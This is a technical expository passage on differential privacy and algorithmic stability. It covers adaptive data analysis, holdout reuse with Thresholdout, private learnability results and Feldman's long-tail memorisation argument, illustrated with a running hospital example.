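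A direct analysis can give a much smaller stability bound than privacy alone. For the hospital's output perturbation with 100,000 patients and $\varepsilon = 1$, comparing two runs with the same noise gives $\gamma \le L\Delta = 0.00043$, while privacy alone gives 0.61. However, the privacy argument needs neither convexity nor a Lipschitz condition, so it also covers discontinuous losses, such as one that counts mistakes. It also applies if the hospital keeps its model secret and only answers requests for predictions. If each answer is $\varepsilon$-private, the expected loss is uniformly stable, and *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2019) applies its bounds to this setting.

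### A stable rule can reveal the whole sample

Stability does not imply privacy. Regularised ERM is stable, but publishing its exact minimiser is not private, because any deterministic rule whose output depends on its data satisfies the privacy definition only with $\delta_{\text{priv}} = 1$, which gives no protection.

The mean of a hundred numbers between 0 and 1 is uniformly stable with $\gamma = 0.02$ under squared loss, but publishing it exactly is not private. Output perturbation makes it $\varepsilon$-private by adding noise, which has typical size 0.1 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Feldman and Vondrak remark that adding noise to the output of a uniformly stable rule usually gives a private rule.

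The difference also matters when confidentiality isn't a concern, because people go on to use the output. Suppose each of $n$ patients has a diagnosis code $x$ from 1 to $N$, and an analyst asks for the sample average of $(n+1)^{-x}$. Replacing a patient changes this average by less than $1/n$. But if we multiply the exact average by $n$ and write it in base $n+1$, the $x$-th digit after the point is the number of patients with code $x$. The analyst can therefore reconstruct the list of codes and then ask what fraction of patients have a code on it. The answer is 1 in the sample, but it could be close to 0 in the population if there are enough rare codes.

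So a very stable answer can lead to a question that overfits completely. *Adaptive Data Analysis with Correlated Observations* (2022) points out that uniform stability is not closed under post-processing. Differential privacy is closed under post-processing, because any event about a result calculated from the output is also an event about the output. In the example, even a little noise in the average would hide all but its first few digits.

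### Questions that depend on earlier answers

Analysts rarely fix all their questions before they see the data. They look at some results, choose which variables to pursue, and test new hypotheses on the same records. The theory of adaptive data analysis models this as a series of queries from an analyst to an algorithm that holds the sample. At each step the analyst picks a function $\phi$ with values between 0 and 1, a choice that may depend on all previous answers, and the algorithm estimates the population mean of $\phi$.

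If the analyst fixes $k$ questions in advance, sample averages are accurate to within $\alpha$ with about $\log k/\alpha^2$ records. If the questions are adaptive, sample averages may need about $k/\alpha^2$ records. Dwork and colleagues treat the analyst and the answering algorithm as one combined algorithm, which takes the sample and outputs the next question. If the answers are private, so is the combined algorithm, whatever the analyst does with them. They then need to show that a private algorithm cannot output a function whose sample average is far from its population mean.

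A bound on the expected gap is too weak when an analyst asks many questions and needs all the answers to be accurate. For $\delta_{\text{priv}} = 0$, Dwork and colleagues prove that the two means differ by more than $\tau$ with probability at most $\delta$, provided that $\varepsilon \le \tau/2$ and $n \ge 12\log(4/\delta)/\tau^2$. For $\tau = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this requires $\varepsilon \le 0.05$ and at least about 5,300 records. A smaller $\delta$ requires a larger $n$ but not a smaller $\varepsilon$. Uniform stability gives no such guarantee, because its stability term grows like $\gamma\log(1/\delta)$ in the worst case.

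Answering many questions efficiently requires a positive $\delta_{\text{priv}}$. In the first version of the theorem, it had to be about $10^{-88}$ for the same $\tau$ and $\delta$. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) relaxed the requirement to $\delta_{\text{priv}} = \delta\varepsilon$, or about 0.0003 here, although with its constants this needs $\varepsilon = 0.0056$ and 142,000 records.

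The proof uses a monitor that is given the true distribution. The monitor runs the conversation on about $1/\delta$ independent samples and reports the answer with the largest error. If a single conversation produced a large error with probability above $\delta$, the monitor would find one at least half the time. But the monitor only processes private outputs, so it is private too, and the stability argument limits its expected gap. Feldman and Vondrak adapted this idea for their 2018 bound on uniformly stable rules.

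Suppose the algorithm adds noise of size $\alpha$ to each average over $n$ records. One record changes an average by at most $1/n$, so each answer has a privacy level of about $1/(n\alpha)$. Over $k$ adaptive answers, the combined level grows only like $\sqrt k$, to about $\sqrt k/(n\alpha)$. For the answers to generalise, this must be at most of order $\alpha$, so about $\sqrt k/\alpha^2$ records are needed.

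The stability proof uses only the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two output distributions assign to the same event. Bounding this distance directly is a weaker requirement than privacy, but the resulting guarantee degrades like $k$ instead of $\sqrt k$.

The table leaves out the constants and logarithmic factors that the papers suppress. It uses $\alpha = 0.05$ and records with 100 yes-or-no attributes, so there are $|X| = 2^{100}$ possible records.

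| Method | Records needed | $k = 10^4$ | $k = 10^{12}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages, questions fixed in advance | $\log k/\alpha^2$ | 3,700 | 11,000 |
| Averages, adaptive questions | $k/\alpha^2$ | 4 million | $4 \times 10^{14}$ |
| Added noise, Dwork and colleagues | $\sqrt k/\alpha^{2.5}$ | 180,000 | $1.8 \times 10^9$ |
| Added noise, Bassily and colleagues | $\sqrt k/\alpha^2$ | 40,000 | $4 \times 10^8$ |
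| Coordinated answers, Bassily and colleagues | $\sqrt{\log\lvert X\rvert}\,\log k/\alpha^3$ | 610,000 | 1.8 million |

The last method keeps a running model of the distribution and uses the sample only when the model's answer is wrong. It can answer a number of questions exponential in $n$, but its running time grows with $|X|$, which makes it impractical when there are $2^{100}$ possible records. Moritz Hardt, Thomas Steinke and Jonathan Ullman showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can answer many more than $n^2$ adaptive questions.

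Bassily and colleagues also note that no private algorithm can substantially reduce the number of records needed, so any large improvement would have to rely on a property weaker than privacy. One candidate is local statistical stability, which Moshe Shenfeld and Katrina Ligett proved in 2019 to be necessary and sufficient for adaptive generalisation. As of 2022, it had not led to new algorithms.

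### Reusing a holdout set

The usual protection against overfitting is a holdout set, which the learner doesn't use for training. It gives an unbiased estimate the first time, but analysts often consult it repeatedly. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates what can go wrong when they do.

The experiment used 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 independent normal attributes and a label decided by a coin toss. No classifier can be right more than half the time on new records. The simulated analyst measured how each attribute correlated with the label and kept those whose correlations had the same sign in both sets and were at least one standard deviation from zero. The final classifier was an unweighted vote among the 500 attributes with the strongest training correlations. Its accuracy was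 over 63 per cent on both the training set and the holdout set.

We can reproduce this number by hand. About 503 attributes pass both tests by chance, and their holdout correlation averages about 1.5 standard deviations, or 0.015. The votes of 500 such attributes lean towards the correct label by 7.6 on average, with a standard deviation of about 22, so the classifier gets 63 per cent of the holdout labels right. The analyst used the holdout set only to check single attributes, but the 500 small biases together made it unreliable for measuring the classifier's accuracy.

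Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, gives the analyst only indirect access to the holdout set. For each function the analyst submits, it compares the training average with the holdout average. If they differ by less than a noisy threshold, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that the two are close. Otherwise it returns the holdout average plus noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

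With a threshold of 0.04 and noise of about 0.01, the same analyst no longer overfitted to the holdout set, and the reported accuracy was correct to within the threshold. In a second simulation, 20 attributes carried a weak signal that allowed an accuracy of at most about 61 per cent. The analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

The proof does not cover these settings. The theorem requires about 17 million holdout records to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, answers accurate to within 0.1 for 1,000 functions, of which up to ten overfit. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that they used less noise than the proof requires.

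Limiting the number of answers an analyst sees also protects against misleading results, without adding noise. After ten yes-or-no answers, there are at most 1,024 possible next questions, so the chance of a misleading result is at most 1,024 times what it would be for a question fixed in advance. This factor doubles with each further answer.

### Which problems can a private learner solve?

By the 2010 theorem, a problem is learnable exactly when it has a stable AERM. Wang, Lei and Fienberg (2015), in *Learning with Differential Privacy*, proved a private counterpart in Vapnik's general setting. When $\delta_{\text{priv}} = 0$, a problem is privately learnable if and only if it has an $\varepsilon$-private AERM with $\varepsilon$ going to zero as $n$ grows. Stability need not be a separate condition because privacy implies it.

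To prove one direction, we add the optimisation error to the stability bound $e^\varepsilon - 1$. To prove the other, we take any private rule that learns the problem and run it on $\sqrt n$ randomly chosen records. As in the 2010 proof, the new rule nearly minimises the empirical risk on every sample. It is also more private, because any given record is probably not chosen. With 10,000 records, $\varepsilon$ falls from 1 to at most 0.047.

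This shortens proofs of private learnability, but fewer problems are learnable with privacy than without it. Kamalika Chaudhuri and Daniel Hsu found a simple problem that is not privately learnable. Each example is a number in $[0,1]$ with a label, and each classifier predicts 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. The VC dimension is 1, so the problem is learnable without privacy.

Suppose a private rule could learn thresholds with expected empirical risk below 0.1, using $n = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Take 30,000 disjoint short intervals and, for each one, form a sample with 50 points labelled 0 in its left half and 50 points labelled 1 in its right half. A threshold outside the interval misclassifies half of these points, so the rule must choose one inside it with probability at least 0.8. Replacing all 100 records changes any probability by a factor of at most $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.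 On the first sample, the rule must therefore choose a threshold in each of the other intervals with probability at least $0.8/22{,}000$. These probabilities add up to more than 1, which is impossible.

The interval $[0,1]$ has room for $e^{\varepsilon n}$ such intervals however large $n$ is, so more data does not help. A computer that stores numbers in 64 bits can distinguish only about $e^{44}$ thresholds, so in that case the obstacle disappears after a few hundred records at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. More generally, binary classification with a finite set of classifiers remains learnable under privacy.

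Allowing a positive $\delta_{\text{priv}}$ can make more problems learnable, depending on how quickly it must shrink as $n$ grows. If it may shrink more slowly than $1/n$, every learnable problem is privately learnable, because a rule can run on a small random part of the sample and expose those records completely. Wang and colleagues showed that thresholds stay unlearnable when $\delta_{\text{priv}}$ is exponentially small, but left the range in between open. For binary classification with $\delta_{\text{priv}}$ somewhat below $1/n^2$, a class is privately learnable exactly when an online learner can bound its total number of mistakes on data that some classifier in the class fits perfectly. Noga Alon, Roi Livni, Maryanthe Malliaris and Shay Moran proved in 2019 that private learnability implies this condition, and Mark Bun, Livni and Moran proved the converse in 2020. Thresholds on $[0,1]$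 fail the condition because an adversary can keep halving the interval in which the threshold might lie.

Privacy also makes some stochastic convex optimisation problems unlearnable. Regularised ERM needs no limit on the dimension $d$, but the lower bound of order $\sqrt d/(\varepsilon n)$ for private learners does not shrink as $n$ grows if $d$ can be arbitrarily large. Linear losses on the unit ball of a Hilbert space are therefore learnable, but not privately learnable by a rule that must return a vector in the ball.

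Wang and colleagues also asked whether every privately learnable problem has uniform convergence, and found no counterexample. Vapnik's trivial problem is one. It takes a class without uniform convergence and adds one hypothesis that is best on every example. A rule that always returns this hypothesis is perfectly private because it ignores the data, but the enlarged class still lacks uniform convergence.

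### Rare cases that appear only once

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that some accuracy may depend on letting single examples influence the model. Many datasets have a long tail, in which a large share of cases belong to subgroups so rare that the sample contains only one member of each. That example may be the learner's only information about its subgroup.

Suppose half of the hospital's patients have common conditions and the other half have one of 5,000 rare conditions, each affecting one patient in 10,000. Each rare condition has a fixed outcome, as if set by its own coin toss, so we can't predict it from the others. In a sample of 10,000 patients, about 1,840 of the rare conditions appear exactly once, and these account for 18.4 per cent of future patients.

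Ann is the only patient in the sample with her condition. A learner that memorises her outcome will be right about everyone else who has it. But for a learner with uniform stability $\gamma$ under the expected number of mistakes, changing Ann's outcome can change the probability of predicting a 1 for her condition by at most $\gamma$. Averaged over the two possible outcomes, its error on such patients is therefore at least $(1-\gamma)/2$. Using the improved bound on $\gamma$, we can calculate the least that privacy adds to the overall error rate:

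| Learner | Bound on $\gamma$ | Extra errors, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Private, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 0.05 | 8.7 |
| Private, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 0.46 | 4.9 |
| Memorises each outcome | 1 | 0 |

The learner that memorises everything makes no training errors on the rare conditions, but it must guess for those it has never seen, which adds about 9 points to its error on new patients. It therefore has a substantial generalisation gap, even though no learner can do better on these conditions.

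This is consistent with the theorem that every learnable problem has a stable learner. With 100,000 patients, only about two of the 5,000 conditions would appear exactly once, and the loss of accuracy would almost vanish. Feldman's argument applies when the tail is so long that larger samples keep adding new rare subgroups.

Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested the idea in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). They trained thousands of image classifiers on random subsets of standard datasets. For each training image, they compared how often classifiers trained with it and classifiers trained without it got its label right. A large difference means the classifiers trained with the image had memorised its label. Removing the memorised images from the training set reduced test accuracy. Many of the test images whose correct classification depended on a single memorised image closely resembled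 it, as we would expect if both came from the same rare subgroup.

Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov found in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) that private training reduced a network's accuracy most for under-represented groups. VaultGemma's large deficit in factual recall fits this pattern.

The weakest assumption in Feldman's model is that rare subgroups have nothing in common. If the hospital could predict the outcome of a rare condition from related conditions, or from a model trained on public data, it would depend less on Ann's record. How much accuracy a learner loses in practice by not memorising such records is therefore an empirical question. Memorised labels may also be wrong, because a learner that sees one odd example can't tell a rare case from a recording error and may have to fit both.

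The argument is also about labels, and remembering that Ann returned to hospital reveals less than storing her whole record. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025), Feldman, Guy Kornowski and Xin Lyu studied how much more a learner must retain. They proved that, for several simple classification problems, an accurate learner with only a few $d$-dimensional examples must keep on the order of $d$ bits of information about them. As in the hospital example, the requirement falls as the sample grows.
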